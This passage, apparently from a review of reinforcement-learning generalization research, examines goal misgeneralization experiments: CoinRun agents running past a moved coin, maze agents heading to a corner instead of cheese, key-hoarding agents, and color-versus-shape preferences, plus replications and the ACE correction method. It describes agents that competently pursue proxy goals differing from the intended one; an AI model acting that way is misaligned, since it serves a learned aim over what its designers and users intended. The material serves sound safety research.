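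Equivalent actions also make it harder to judge whether an agent has finished learning from its *entropy*, the spread of probability that PPO's entropy bonus rewards. With fifteen actions, entropy runs from 0, when the policy is certain, to about 2.71, when all actions are equally likely. A high value doesn't necessarily mean that training has failed. Entropy was above 2.0, a cutoff Keshari chose, in six of the eight games, but in four of those six the sampled agents were clearly better than random. The games have only 4 to 11 actions with distinct effects, and 32% to 66% of the measured entropy was spread over actions that do the same thing.

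Keshari then looked at the released code of twelve earlier Procgen projects. Eleven of them test agents on held-out levels, and all eleven sample the actions of their PPO-type agents. In nine of these, the code that runs the test doesn't explicitly choose between sampling and another rule. Keshari doesn't claim that any published result is wrong, and sampling was the better rule for most of the agents for which nobody had made the choice. Keshari recommends that researchers state which rule they used, fix the random selection of test levels and report the random floor for both sets of levels. When Keshari compared the held-out scores of two network designs on Heist, whether the difference was statistically significant depended on which levels the test drew.

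The study's main weakness is how little training the agents had. Their average normalized return on held-out levels was 0.19, and in CoinRun and BossFight they did clearly worse than the original agents at the same number of steps. Keshari also acknowledges writing the plan for the statistical tests after seeing a first set of results. Agents with more training may well be more certain of their actions, in which case the choice of rule should matter less, as it did in StarPilot.

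The finding about Heist does hold up with more training. After 25 million steps, Keshari's agents solved 69% of their training levels but still only 30% of new ones, compared with 32% for the random player. The original Procgen agents finished with similarly low scores on new Heist levels, judging by the published graph.

### Seeds and controlled changes

Kirk and colleagues have a different objection, about the levels themselves. They surveyed 55 environments for testing generalization and separated those where a researcher can only choose a seed from those where she can directly set particular features, such as the colors or the strength of gravity. Procgen is the first kind, so her only real choice is how many levels to train on. If an agent does badly on new levels, she can't easily tell whether wider chasms or unfamiliar backgrounds are to blame, because the seed changes everything at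 once. She would have to label the generated levels or take the generator apart.

For this reason Kirk and colleagues argue that relying purely on procedural generation "is not conducive to progress" in the field. They still consider level generators necessary for producing enough variety, but they recommend environments that combine a generator with features the researcher controls. Their examples are Obstacle Tower, a 3D game with generated layouts and adjustable visual features, and MiniHack, where a researcher can specify as much of a level as she likes and let the generator fill in the rest.

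Researchers who can control single features can also choose which ones vary together. For example, an agent might train with varying friction and normal gravity, or with varying gravity and normal friction, but never with both changed at once. Testing it with low friction and low gravity then shows whether it can combine what it learned separately. Kirk and colleagues, who give this example, expect the test to be harder than if friction and gravity had varied together in training.

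CoinRun places the coin at the end of the level for every seed, so a test that separates the two requires changing the generator.

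## CoinRun with the coin moved

In ordinary CoinRun, running to the coin and running to the right-hand end earn the same reward. Langosco and colleagues separated the two by training agents on the ordinary game and then testing them on levels with the coin somewhere else. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they often ran to the end without collecting the coin.

### A project at AI Safety Camp

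The experiment came out of the 2021 AI Safety Camp, a program that forms small teams to work on research projects. Jack Koch, Lauro Langosco, Jacob Pfau, James Le and Lee Sharkey worked on this one. jbkjr and Langosco (2021), in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, presented it on the forum LessWrong in June, shortly after the first preprint. (jbkjr is Koch's user name.)

Since 2019, when Evan Hubinger and four coauthors published *Risks from Learned Optimization*, AI safety researchers had been discussing the worry that a system trained on a perfectly chosen reward could still pursue some other aim once its surroundings changed. According to jbkjr and Langosco, nobody had yet demonstrated this in an experiment. The abstract in the 2022 conference proceedings claims "the first explicit empirical demonstrations". The word "explicit" seems well chosen, since Justesen and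 colleagues had already raised a similar possibility about their Zelda agents in 2018.

The team wanted an example as memorable as OpenAI's CoastRunners agent, which went in circles collecting points in a boat-racing game and never finished the race. That agent had become the standard illustration of a badly chosen reward. jbkjr and Langosco thought many AI safety researchers would find the team's result obvious, and they mainly hoped to convince machine learning researchers who did not work on safety.

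Langosco and colleagues were concerned about systems much more capable than a CoinRun agent. An incompetent agent can only cause accidents, whereas an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can use its skills to bring about very bad outcomes. In the preprint, they added that their experiments show such failures exist but "do not prove that they will occur in problems of interest."

Hubinger and Rohin Shah, whose term "goal misgeneralization" the team later adopted, advised them throughout.

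### One change to the game

Langosco and colleagues trained their agents on unmodified CoinRun. They used Procgen's hard setting, PPO and an IMPALA network without memory, and trained each agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, which took about 30 hours on one GPU. The coin stands next to a wall at the right-hand end, and touching it ends the episode, so during training the agent almost never stands at that wall while the episode is still running.

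The test uses a modified level generator that puts the coin in a random place the character can reach. The obstacles, graphics and reward are of the same kind as in training. The test is zero-shot, meaning the agent gets no training on the modified levels.

In the Procgen experiments, closing the generalization gap took up to 10,000 levels. These agents trained on 100,000, so a lack of ordinary variety doesn't explain their behavior when the coin was moved. The training levels differ in their obstacles, lengths and backgrounds, but none of them penalizes an agent for ignoring the coin.

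On the shifted levels, the agents generally ran past the coin and on to the wall. They sometimes picked it up by accident when it lay in their path. Langosco and colleagues report that the behavior in each of their experiments was consistent across training runs with ten different random seeds.

jbkjr and Langosco saw the same behavior in an agent they hadn't trained. OpenAI had published this CoinRun agent along with *Understanding RL Vision*, a 2020 article about what such a network responds to. On the moved-coin levels, the agent also ignored the coin unless it ran into it. In a comment on the post, Jacob Hilton, one of the article's authors, pointed out that the test also changed the images. OpenAI had trained the agent on the original CoinRun, whose images contain small squares that show the character's speed, while the test used the Procgen version, which lacks them. Hilton still had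 "no doubt" that the end of the level was a better description of the agent's aim than the coin.

### Why right and not the coin?

jbkjr and Langosco suggest that the agents learned to head right because that rule is so simple in terms of actions. An agent can follow it by pressing much the same buttons on every level, whereas heading for the coin also requires finding the coin in the image. The 2022 paper makes a similar suggestion about proxy goals in general. It expects agents to learn those that are easier to learn than the intended goal, either because they depend on simpler features or because they provide more frequent feedback.

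The blind agent from the Procgen study collected the coin on about half of the ordinary levels, which makes this explanation more plausible for CoinRun. A new agent can therefore earn a lot of reward by running to the right, even before it has learned to recognize a coin. After that, it mainly needs to learn how to survive the obstacles, because the coin is at the end of the level.

The moved-coin test doesn't show whether the agents were heading right or heading for the tall wall at the end of each level. Langosco and colleagues investigated this with separate tests of the trained network, but they think the basic result requires only that some plausible proxy goal fit the behavior.

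### The same agent with altered contrast

In the slides for their conference talk, Langosco and colleagues compared moving the coin with changing the contrast of the images that the agent receives. They presented the result of the contrast change as a capability failure. The slides don't give a failure rate, so this is only an illustration, but it agrees with the sharp drop in success that Lee and colleagues had found after changing only the background of a level.

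The comparison helps explain why moving the coin is a clean test. Changing the contrast affects the whole image, including the obstacles the agent has to avoid, so an agent that then plays badly can probably no longer interpret what it sees. Moving the coin leaves the obstacles looking as they did in training, so the agent can still use everything it learned about jumping over them, and an observer can see where it goes.

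### A few training levels with the coin elsewhere

Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the coin placed randomly in 0% to 20% of the training levels. At 2%, this would be about 2,000 of the 100,000 levels. The agents that saw random-coin levels in training are the only ones in the paper not tested zero-shot, because the test levels are of the same kind.

Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and larger shares reduced it further. Langosco and colleagues plot the failure rates but don't give the numbers. In a comment on jbkjr and Langosco's post, adamShimi read the 2021 version of the plot as showing that the 2% share cut goal misgeneralization to about a third.

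Surprisingly, moving the coin in just 2% of training levels taught agents to go after it much more often. An agent that ignored the coin would lose reward on even fewer levels than that, since it would still pick up some of the moved coins by accident. An experimenter who looked only at the average training reward might not notice the loss. Langosco and colleagues added very little variety compared with what the obstacles and backgrounds already provided, but only the added variety made heading for the coin earn more reward than heading right.

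The plot has two curves, and they come from different levels:

- *Capability failure* is the share of training levels on which the agent dies or gets stuck, and so reaches neither the coin nor the end.
- *Goal misgeneralization* is the share of shifted levels on which the agent misses the coin and reaches the end.

The two rates therefore can't be added to give a total failure rate. The plot also doesn't show how often the agents died on the shifted levels. This may not matter much for an agent that simply runs right, because it meets the same kinds of obstacles as in training. But an agent that goes after the coin may have to enter places it would otherwise have avoided, and it could die there, which would count as neither a capability failure nor goal misgeneralization. So a lower rate of goal misgeneralization doesn't necessarily mean that the agent collected correspondingly more coins.

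The curve for capability failure has a similar problem. adamShimi noticed that these failures became more common as more of the training levels had randomly placed coins. He wondered whether agents trained with a few such levels learn that running right is not enough before they get good at going for the coin. The way failures were counted suggests another explanation. The training levels change along the series, and a level with the coin in an awkward place may be harder than one with the coin at the end.

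### An invisible coin

An agent that ignores the coin will still touch it on some levels, so its rate of goal misgeneralization can't be 100%. To find out how high the rate could be, Langosco and colleagues measured a baseline: how often a player that treats the coin as invisible would run into it anyway. The share of remaining levels gives an estimate of how often an agent that ignores the coin would miss it.

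Even the agents that had only seen the coin at the right-hand end missed it less often than this baseline. Langosco and colleagues mention this result in one sentence without discussing it. If it is reliable, the visible coin slightly affected where the agents went, and the statement that they generally ignored it "completely" is a little too strong. The agents may have had a weak tendency to go to the coin as well as a much stronger tendency to go right.

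This also affects how we interpret the 2% result. If the ordinary agents already responded to the coin a little, a small number of random-coin levels may only have needed to strengthen that response, rather than teach the agent from nothing that the coin is worth collecting.

### The replication at DeepMind

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment at DeepMind in *Goal Misgeneralization*. Rohin Shah had advised the original team, so the replication wasn't entirely independent, but the training differed in almost every respect. Shah and colleagues used V-MPO, another actor-critic algorithm, and a larger network with an LSTM for memory. They trained on almost 100 million levels and tested on levels from other seeds. They averaged their results over ten training runs, with 1,000 test episodes for each.

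With the coin in the middle of the level, agents trained on ordinary CoinRun again ran on to the end, typically ignored the coin and scored low. Since these agents trained on about a thousand times as many levels as the original agents, this is even stronger evidence that more levels of the ordinary kind don't solve the problem. It also shows that the failure doesn't depend on PPO, or on a network that sees only one image at a time.

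Shah and colleagues also tested the ordinary agent on moved-coin levels, once with the coin visible and once with it invisible, and the rewards were nearly identical. They concluded that the agent collected coins by accident on its way to the end. This differs slightly from the baseline of Langosco and colleagues, in which the visible coin seemed to have a small effect. The agents and levels were too different to say which result is more typical. In both studies, any attraction to the coin was far too weak to overcome the tendency to run right.

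Shah and colleagues also varied the coin's position in training. On every level, they placed the coin at random within a section at the right-hand end, rather than putting it in a random place on a few levels. They picked a horizontal position, in steps of 10% of the level's length, and dropped the coin until it landed on something solid.

Varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level during training was enough for DeepMind's agents to learn to collect coins anywhere in the level. This is probably the more impressive of the two results on variety, because the agents in the 2% experiment had occasionally seen coins all over the level, while DeepMind's agents had never seen one in the first 80%. DeepMind's agents had apparently learned something about the coin itself, and not just where to look.

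DeepMind's measurements also add information missing from the original plot. Shah and colleagues report the average reward on shifted levels, which an agent can earn only by getting the coin. If the agents with more varied training had stopped running to the wall but died before reaching the coin, their rewards would have stayed low.

The two studies don't show how much variety an agent needs in general. In one, a small fraction of levels had the coin anywhere. In the other, every level had the coin in a small region, and in most of them it was short of the very end. Both changes are cheap in CoinRun because the experimenters already knew that the coin's position was what they had to vary. (Later experiments in simpler games looked for the threshold more systematically.)

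### How often does the ordinary agent get the coin?

An agent described as ignoring the coin can still get it on many levels where the coin has been moved. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way, with 100,000 ordinary levels and 200 million steps, and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in a random place. It got the coin on 59.13% of them.

As a baseline, a scripted player ignored the image and picked at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right. It got the coin on 55.50% of the levels. The trained agent, after 200 million steps, was only 3.63 percentage points better.

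The scripted player's score seems high for such a crude script, but it is consistent with the blind agent's success on ordinary levels, where every coin is at the far end. A coin in a random place is often closer to the start, with fewer obstacles before it, so many of the moved-coin levels are not distinguishing levels.

Armstrong and colleagues argue that the trained agent's small advantage could come entirely from its greater skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. To check this, they watched it play. On one level, the agent passed the coin and kept jumping against the right-hand wall, even though the coin was still visible behind it and no obstacle kept it from going back.

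Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their score is "quite different" from the one in the plot by Langosco and colleagues. One of the original researchers told them that the earlier study had used a different baseline, but that their scoring method was reasonable. The two groups therefore disagree more about how to measure the agent's behavior than about what the agent does. Langosco and colleagues counted levels on which the agent both missed the coin and reached the end, whereas Armstrong and colleagues counted levels on which it got the coin. The 41% of levels on which Armstrong and colleagues' agent failed therefore include any levels on which it died or got stuck before reaching the coin or the end.

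The two baselines also have different uses. The scripted player is less skilled than the trained agent and ignores the coin, so a difference between their scores could come from either. Making the coin invisible to a trained agent, as Shah and colleagues did, leaves its skill the same and removes only the sight of the coin. This is the better test of whether the agent responds to the coin. The scripted player is more useful for judging the raw success rate, because it shows how much of that rate requires no learning.

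With 50,000 test levels, a difference of 3.63 points is much too large to be due to chance in the choice of levels. A second training run might still give a different figure, and Armstrong and colleagues report only one percentage for each kind of agent.

### ACE: guessing the goal from new images

Armstrong and colleagues mainly aimed to correct the agent's behavior without giving it rewards on the new levels. Their method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), is proprietary to Aligned AI, the company where two of them work. The paper describes the method's inputs and outputs but doesn't explain the central step in enough detail for others to reproduce it.

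The idea is to work out several goals that would explain the training rewards equally well, and then to choose between them. In CoinRun, it worked as follows:

1. The agent trained on ordinary levels, which provided examples of situations with and without a reward. Each example consisted of the last two images and a gray bar that encoded the action.
2. The agent explored 50 levels with the coin in a random place, moving mainly to the right. It saved the images from the first 50 steps of each level, up to 2,500 in all, and received no rewards.
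3. ACE compared these images with the earlier examples and produced two candidate reward functions. One corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.
4. A person looked at one typical image for each candidate and picked the one that showed the intended goal.
5. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps on moved-coin levels. It used the chosen reward function to calculate its own rewards and received none from the game.

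In another version, which Armstrong and colleagues call "prudent", nobody makes a choice in the fourth step. The agent tries to maximize the average of the two candidates instead. They tested all their players on 50,000 moved-coin levels:

| Player | Levels on which it got the coin | Difference from scripted player |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted player | 55.50% | – |
| Ordinary agent | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
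| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| ACE agent with a human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

Armstrong and colleagues describe the best result as a more than fourfold improvement (16.20 against 3.63), but that ratio depends heavily on the choice of baseline. The ACE agent got the coin on about 13 more levels out of every 100 than the ordinary agent did, and still missed it on 28. This is a real improvement, but a smaller one than the paper's subtitle, "Solving Goal Misgeneralisation", suggests.

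ACE did change the agent's behavior in the intended direction. On the level where the ordinary agent kept jumping against the wall, the ACE agent went back for the coin. On another, the ordinary agent stayed on the left and never passed a group of monsters, while the ACE agent jumped straight to a coin near them. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to the ordinary agent trying to get past the monsters to the right. However, an agent stuck there reaches neither the coin nor the end of the level, so it also fails at the proxy goal. Some of ACE's advantage may therefore come from levels where the wrong goal was not the only problem.

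The claim that ACE uses "no new reward information" also needs some qualification, because the person who chose between the two images told the agent which goal was intended. The agent saw no rewards on the new levels, but this choice gave it a single bit of information that the ordinary training levels can't supply. Without that choice, the prudent agent still did about 6 points better than the ordinary agent, half the improvement of the version with a human choice.

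ACE also saw images from moved-coin levels and then practiced on such levels for 100,000 steps, while the ordinary agent did neither. The extra practice was short compared with the original 200 million steps, but it means that ACE's test was not zero-shot. A fairer comparison would include an agent that had the same extra practice but calculated its rewards from the other candidate goal, reaching the right-hand end. Its score would show how much of the 13-point improvement came from the change of goal and how much from getting used to the new levels.

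Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels is a much simpler remedy than ACE, but someone must know in advance which feature to vary and provide correct rewards on those levels. ACE is meant for cases where the difference between two goals becomes apparent only after training, when new images are available but new rewards are not. Armstrong and colleagues hope it could eventually become a full solution to goal misgeneralization. Their evidence comes from one game with two obvious candidate goals, which a person could tell apart by looking at two pictures.

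## Mazes with the cheese in one corner, and a game with too many keys

In CoinRun, OpenAI's designers had already put the coin at the right-hand end of every level. For two further experiments, Langosco and colleagues changed the training levels too. In a maze game that normally places the cheese at random, they put it in the same corner of every training maze. They also built a game in which keys are scarce in training and plentiful in the test.

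### Two proposals from 2019

Both ideas came from posts on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical AI safety discussion. In "Towards an empirical investigation of inner alignment", Evan Hubinger asked for an experiment in which a trained system stays capable in new surroundings but pursues the wrong aim. (*Inner alignment* means that the aim a system has learned matches the one its training rewarded.) His example was an agent that trains on small mazes with a green arrow at the end, then faces a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else. Hubinger wanted the agent to reach the end of the maze, so an agent that followed the arrow would have failed. Langosco and colleagues swapped the roles in their maze, making the object the intended goal and the place the proxy.

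A few days later, Matthew Barnett proposed the game with keys and chests. Rohin Shah summarized both posts in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research. He would have preferred a more complex game, but he liked the pattern in Barnett's, where an agent must do one thing before it can be rewarded for another. He thought it "particularly likely" that even AI systems of the time would learn to pursue the first thing competently.

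Langosco and colleagues date Hubinger's post to 2020, but it must be from 2019, because Barnett was responding to it in a post they date to 2019. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) also gives 2019 for a companion post. Hubinger listed several other experiments there, including training agents where more than one objective fits the reward, as in the altered maze.

### Cheese in the corner

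Procgen's Maze game puts the cheese at a random spot in every maze. Langosco and colleagues moved it to the upper right corner of every training maze, but the walls still changed from level to level. For the shifted test, they used the ordinary game, with the cheese placed at random.

In the test, the agent ignored the cheese and went to the upper right corner.

The game builds its mazes with Kruskal's algorithm, which starts with every wall in place, considers the walls in random order, and removes a wall only if the cells on either side are not yet connected. The finished maze has exactly one route between any two cells. An agent that only pressed up and right would soon reach a dead end, so one that reaches the corner of an unfamiliar maze has learned something about navigating mazes.

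jbkjr and Langosco first explained this result in the same way as the one in CoinRun, by saying that the proxy is simple in terms of actions. In a comment on their post, adamShimi objected that finding the top right corner of a maze seems much more complex than always moving right. The objection seems correct, and the 2022 paper describes the corner as a *location proxy* instead. It may still be easier to learn than the cheese, since the corner doesn't move.

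### Letting the cheese move a little

David Krueger, who joined the project after the first preprint, proposed training more agents on mazes with the cheese placed at random within a region in the upper right corner. The region's size ranged from 1 to 16, presumably the side of a square measured in cells. At size 1, the cheese was always in the corner. At size 4, it could be in up to 16 places, so an agent that walked to the corner and stayed there would often miss it.

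Langosco and colleagues tested these agents on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. The agents did better when the cheese had been placed within a larger region during training. This shows that the same training method can teach an agent to find the cheese, so the original failure wasn't due to the game being too hard. But the agents kept using the corner as a proxy until the region was what the paper calls "quite large", without giving a size.

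Langosco and colleagues call this somewhat surprising. Once the cheese can be a few cells away from the corner, going to the corner no longer earns the full reward, so training should push the agent toward the cheese.

The agent probably does learn to look for the cheese, but only as far as the training levels require. It can go to the upper right first and look for the cheese once it is there. This plan works on every training level, even though the cheese is not always exactly in the corner, but it fails when the cheese is at the lower left. The result is then less puzzling, because moving the cheese around within a small region teaches the agent to search that region, and nothing in training teaches it to look elsewhere.

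The contrast with CoinRun remains puzzling. When Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position within the last 20% of each level, their agents learned to collect coins anywhere. The two studies used different networks and very different numbers of levels, which may fully explain the contrast.

The way each game displays its levels may also matter. CoinRun centers the image on the character, so a nearby coin looks much the same halfway through a level as near the end. Maze shows the whole maze, so cheese at the lower left appears in a part of the image where the agent has never seen it. Trumpp and colleagues found in BigFish that the IMPALA network is sensitive to position. A network that has only seen cheese at the upper right has had no chance to learn how to act when the cheese is at the lower left.

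If so, the agent may be partly blind to the cheese, which is different from seeing it and preferring the corner. The region series can't separate these two possibilities, since an agent would go to the corner in both cases. (Other researchers later looked inside a maze network to find out what it responds to.)

adamShimi had also wondered whether a proxy is easier to correct when it is nearly as complex as the intended goal. If reaching the corner is harder to learn than running right, the maze agents should then have needed less variety than the CoinRun agents. They seem to have needed more. This is weak evidence, though, because in the 2% experiment on CoinRun the few altered levels had coins all over, whereas every maze in a given training set kept the cheese inside the same region.

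### Is the result trivial?

An agent may seem certain to learn to go to the corner if the cheese is there in every training maze. Hubinger had foreseen this objection. According to the Alignment Newsletter's summary, he wanted an environment with several proxies that are not identical in training. Neither the basic corner maze nor ordinary CoinRun meets this condition.

Langosco and colleagues concede much of this. They describe the problem as *underspecification*, which means that a network can learn many different patterns that fit the training data equally well, so the designer may have to supply more information to single out the right one. In CoinRun and the corner maze, they write, goal misgeneralization is "unavoidable" if the inductive biases of the algorithm don't match the intended behavior. (An inductive bias is a learning method's tendency to settle on one pattern rather than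 another when both fit the data.)

On this view, there was never any doubt that the agent could learn the wrong goal. The experiment shows which of two equally rewarding goals it did learn, and it could have learned to seek the cheese instead. The finding is more about PPO and this network than about mazes. Whether the result counts as a failure also depends on what the experimenters intended. If they had wanted the agent to reach the end of the maze rather than the object marking it, as Hubinger did in his example, the same agent would have passed.

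Langosco and colleagues also argue that the conditions for goal misgeneralization are easy to meet outside the laboratory, because almost every real problem requires varied training and complex environments are full of proxies. The corner maze can't support this claim, because the experimenters put the proxy there themselves. CoinRun is better evidence, since its designers fixed the coin's position for reasons unrelated to creating a proxy.

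The region series is a stronger response to the charge of triviality than either argument. With regions of size 2 or larger, the cheese was not always in the corner, yet the agents still favored the corner. The response is incomplete because going to the upper right and then to the cheese still worked perfectly in training.

### Twice as many chests, then twice as many keys

Keys and Chests, which Langosco and colleagues adapted from Procgen's Heist, goes further because its proxy is imperfect from the start. The agent moves through a maze that contains keys and chests. It collects any key it comes across, and if it has a key when it comes across a chest, the chest opens and uses up one key. The agent receives a reward for each chest it opens, but none for collecting keys.

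The training levels have twice as many chests as keys, and the test levels have twice as many keys as chests. The rules and the reward stay the same.

Collecting keys earns nothing by itself, even in training, but the number of keys limits how much reward an agent can earn there. Suppose a training level has 4 keys and 8 chests. The agent can open only 4 chests, and it needs every key to do so. If a test level has 8 keys and 4 chests, the agent can use only 4 keys, and the other 4 are useless.

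On the test levels, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it also tried to collect the keys in its own inventory, displayed in the top right corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the episode doing this instead of opening the remaining chests.

Barnett had expected the agent to develop what the Alignment Newsletter's summary calls an "urge" to pick up keys, and thought it might ignore the chests altogether. The summary compares this to the human urge for food, which developed when food was scarce and persists now that it isn't. The actual agent still opened chests. Langosco and colleagues describe it as having learned to collect as many keys as possible "while sometimes visiting chests".

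"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" suggests that the agent learned to collect keys partly because it gets to a key more often than it opens a chest. This may be true of a beginner that picks up keys without using them. It can't be true to any great extent of a skilled agent on the training levels, since almost every key it finds goes into a chest. A key also earns no reward by itself. Its advantage is more likely that the agent reaches it before the chest. An accurate critic would predict more reward as soon as the agent holds a key, and PPO would then strengthen the actions that led to the key before any chest has opened.

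### What a surplus key costs

Collecting useless keys takes time, and each step of delay multiplies the value of later rewards by 0.999. Langosco and colleagues point out that hoarding keys therefore lowers the agent's discounted return.

Suppose the level has 8 keys and 4 chests, each chest is worth 1 point, and it takes 20 steps to get from any object to the next. An efficient player picks up a key, opens a chest, and repeats this three times. It opens the chests at steps 40, 80, 120 and 160, so its discounted return is

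$$0.999^{40}+0.999^{80}+0.999^{120}+0.999^{160}\approx 3.62$$

A player that hoards might open the first three chests at the same times and then pick up all five remaining keys before it goes to the last chest. Four of these keys are useless, and collecting them delays the last chest by 80 steps, to step 240. The table also includes a player that collects all the keys before it opens any chest, and one that opens three chests and then spends the rest of the episode on the inventory display.

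| Player | Chests opened at steps | Total reward | Discounted return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes only the keys it needs | 40, 80, 120, 160 | 4 | 3.62 |
| Takes all keys before the last chest | 40, 80, 120, 240 | 4 | 3.56 |
| Takes all keys, then opens the chests | 180, 200, 220, 240 | 4 | 3.24 |
| Opens three chests, then chases the display | 40, 80, 120 | 3 | 2.77 |

Taking every key before the last chest reduces the discounted return by less than 2%, and collecting all the keys first reduces it by only about 10%. Leaving a chest unopened reduces it much more.

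Langosco and colleagues tracked the agent's average return throughout training, and it was much lower on the levels with many keys than on the training levels. Delay alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference unless the mazes are far larger than in the example. Either the agent often left chests unopened, perhaps because it was busy with the inventory display or ran out of time, or the test levels offered less reward.

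The paper gives the ratio of keys to chests but not the numbers, so the agent's reward may have dropped because the test levels offered less of it. If the experimenters swapped the two numbers, a perfect player would open equally many chests on both kinds of level, and the drop would be due to the agent's behavior. If a training level had 6 keys and 12 chests and a test level had 6 keys and 3 chests, the best possible reward would fall by half for any player. An agent trained from scratch on the many-keys levels would have been a useful comparison, like the one Farebrother and colleagues made for the variable-speed mode of Freeway.

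### A goal, a habit or poor planning

The objection that the result is trivial mostly doesn't apply to Keys and Chests, but the agent's goal is less clear there than in the maze. A mouse that walks to an empty corner has clearly gone to the wrong place, while an agent that collects too many keys and then opens a chest has still done what it is rewarded for, only inefficiently.

Langosco and colleagues classify collecting keys as an *instrumental goal*, one that is useful only as a means to the intended goal but that the agent has come to pursue for its own sake. In the forum post, jbkjr and Langosco said they were applying the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting a system's behavior by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. This works fairly well for most of the agent's behavior on the test levels. Someone who assumed the agent wanted keys would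 correctly predict its detours.

The visits to the inventory display fit this description less well than they seem to. The display shows keys that the agent already has, so an agent that aimed to own as many keys as possible would gain nothing by going there, but one that had merely learned to move toward anything that looks like a key would still go. In training, the display probably seldom showed many keys at once, because there was usually a chest nearby to use them on, so the agent had little opportunity to learn that it can't reach these pictures. Moving toward them would then be a habit formed where it was always useful. An agent that spends the rest of an episode trying to reach a picture is also stuck, and Langosco and colleagues counted getting stuck in CoinRun as a capability failure.

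Poor planning could also explain the detours. To know that it has enough keys, an agent must compare the number it holds with the number of chests left. It never needed to do this in training, because the keys always ran out first. So an agent that is trying to open chests might still collect too many keys because it can't tell when to stop. Adding a few levels with surplus keys to the training set might not help much, because the mistake barely reduces the agent's reward on a level like the one in the example.

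adamShimi suggested another description of the agent's behavior, "collect all the keys and then open all the chests", and asked whether the agent did go on to open all the chests when it didn't get stuck. If it did, it would earn the full reward, just later than necessary. Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization requires a low reward in the test, so an agent like that would hardly qualify.

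To make the result more precise, Barnett proposed comparing the trained agent with two scripted players, one that collects keys as efficiently as possible and one that does the same for opening chests. Langosco and colleagues report no such comparison. It would show which player the agent resembles more, though it might not distinguish a habit from a goal, since either would lead the agent to the nearest key. Levels with the surplus keys far away and an unopened chest close by would help to rule out poor planning. An agent seeking chests but bad at counting has little reason to walk past a chest it can already open, whereas an agent seeking keys would pass the chest to reach the surplus keys.

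## Mazes in which color and shape part

In the corner maze and in Keys and Chests, the reward function still determined what the agent should do on the test levels. This was not true of a second maze experiment, in which Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line.

### A yellow gem or a red line

The experiment used Procgen's Maze game with a yellow line in place of the cheese. The line's position changed from maze to maze, so the agent couldn't rely on a fixed location as it could in the corner maze. In the test mazes, the gem and the red line were placed randomly. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time, in a sample of 102. Langosco and colleagues except occasional episodes in which the agent got stuck in a corner, so the 89% probably covers only the episodes in which it reached one of the objects.

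In the preprint *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) described an earlier version of the experiment with different shapes but the same colors, yellow and red. They trained an agent to reach a yellow gem, then tested it with a yellow star and a red gem. The agent went for the star, again following color rather than shape.

Every rewarded object in training was both yellow and a line, so the rewards give no information about objects with only one of those features. Choosing the yellow gem in the test is goal misgeneralization only if the designer wanted lines rather than yellow objects. The definition of goal misgeneralization requires a low test reward, which nobody can calculate before deciding which object earns it. The experiment therefore measures only whether the agent prefers color or shape.

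### What the agent could see

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) repeated the experiment with the original code. Their agents also reliably went for the yellow gem in several training runs with different random seeds. But the researchers found that one of the objects was often missing from the images the agents received.

The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels and shrinks the picture to 64 by 64 for the agent, so a cell in the largest mazes is only two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, the line disappeared in about half and the gem in about 20%. When an object remained visible, it was one to four colored pixels. Two smaller flaws were that the gem and the line were slightly different yellows and that the red line had a few yellow pixels.

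Ramanauskas and Şimşek call the original result relatively weak for this reason. Suppose the two objects disappear independently, and an agent with no preference goes to whichever one it can see, choosing at random when it sees both or neither. By a rough calculation, it would reach the gem first in about 65% of mazes. The observed 89% is well above that, so the agent probably did favor the yellow gem, but the result should be compared with a baseline closer to 65% than to 50%.

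### A thousand agents in a smaller maze

To avoid these problems, Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler game. Every maze is 5 by 5 cells, both shapes are clearly visible, and the colors are pure. The mazes have no dead ends, so an agent can always reach one object without crossing the other. Training takes about 40 minutes on a GPU instead of 40 hours, so they were able to train more than 1,000 agents.

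The researchers tested each agent on 1,000 held-out levels. They used average episode length to check whether the agent was still competent, since a trained agent needs about 4 steps to reach an object and a random one needs 96. They measured its preference by the share of levels on which it reached a given object first. An agent that pursues only one object still sometimes steps on the other by accident. This happened about 20% of the time in a test with an invisible second object, so they treated 80% as a full preference.

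Their main experiment trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which determines the network's starting weights and the training levels. When offered a red line and a yellow gem, most agents strongly preferred the gem, as in the original study, though several had no preference.

They then changed the color of the line in the test. With a green line beside the yellow gem, many of the same agents chose the line, while others still chose the gem. Both groups remained competent. An experimenter who trained one agent and tested it only with a green line could have reported a preference for shape or for color, depending on the seed.

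### One channel out of three

Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose an explanation based on how computers store color. An image reaches the network as three grids of numbers, called channels, one each for red, green and blue. A yellow pixel has high numbers in the red and green channels and a zero in the blue one. An agent that has to find a yellow line can use the red channel, the green channel or both, and nothing in training favors one over another.

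Suppose an agent has learned to use the green channel. In that channel, a pure green line looks exactly like the yellow line from training, while the yellow gem is equally bright but the wrong shape, so the agent goes for the line. An agent that uses the red channel can't easily see the green line, so it goes for the gem. The main difference between the two agents is the channel they use, though an observer would say that one prefers shape and the other color.

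Maze's textured backgrounds may explain why agents chose the red line much less often than the green one. The backgrounds' colors are unevenly spread over the three channels, which makes some objects easier to see in one channel than in another. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, the difference between red and green lines mostly disappeared.

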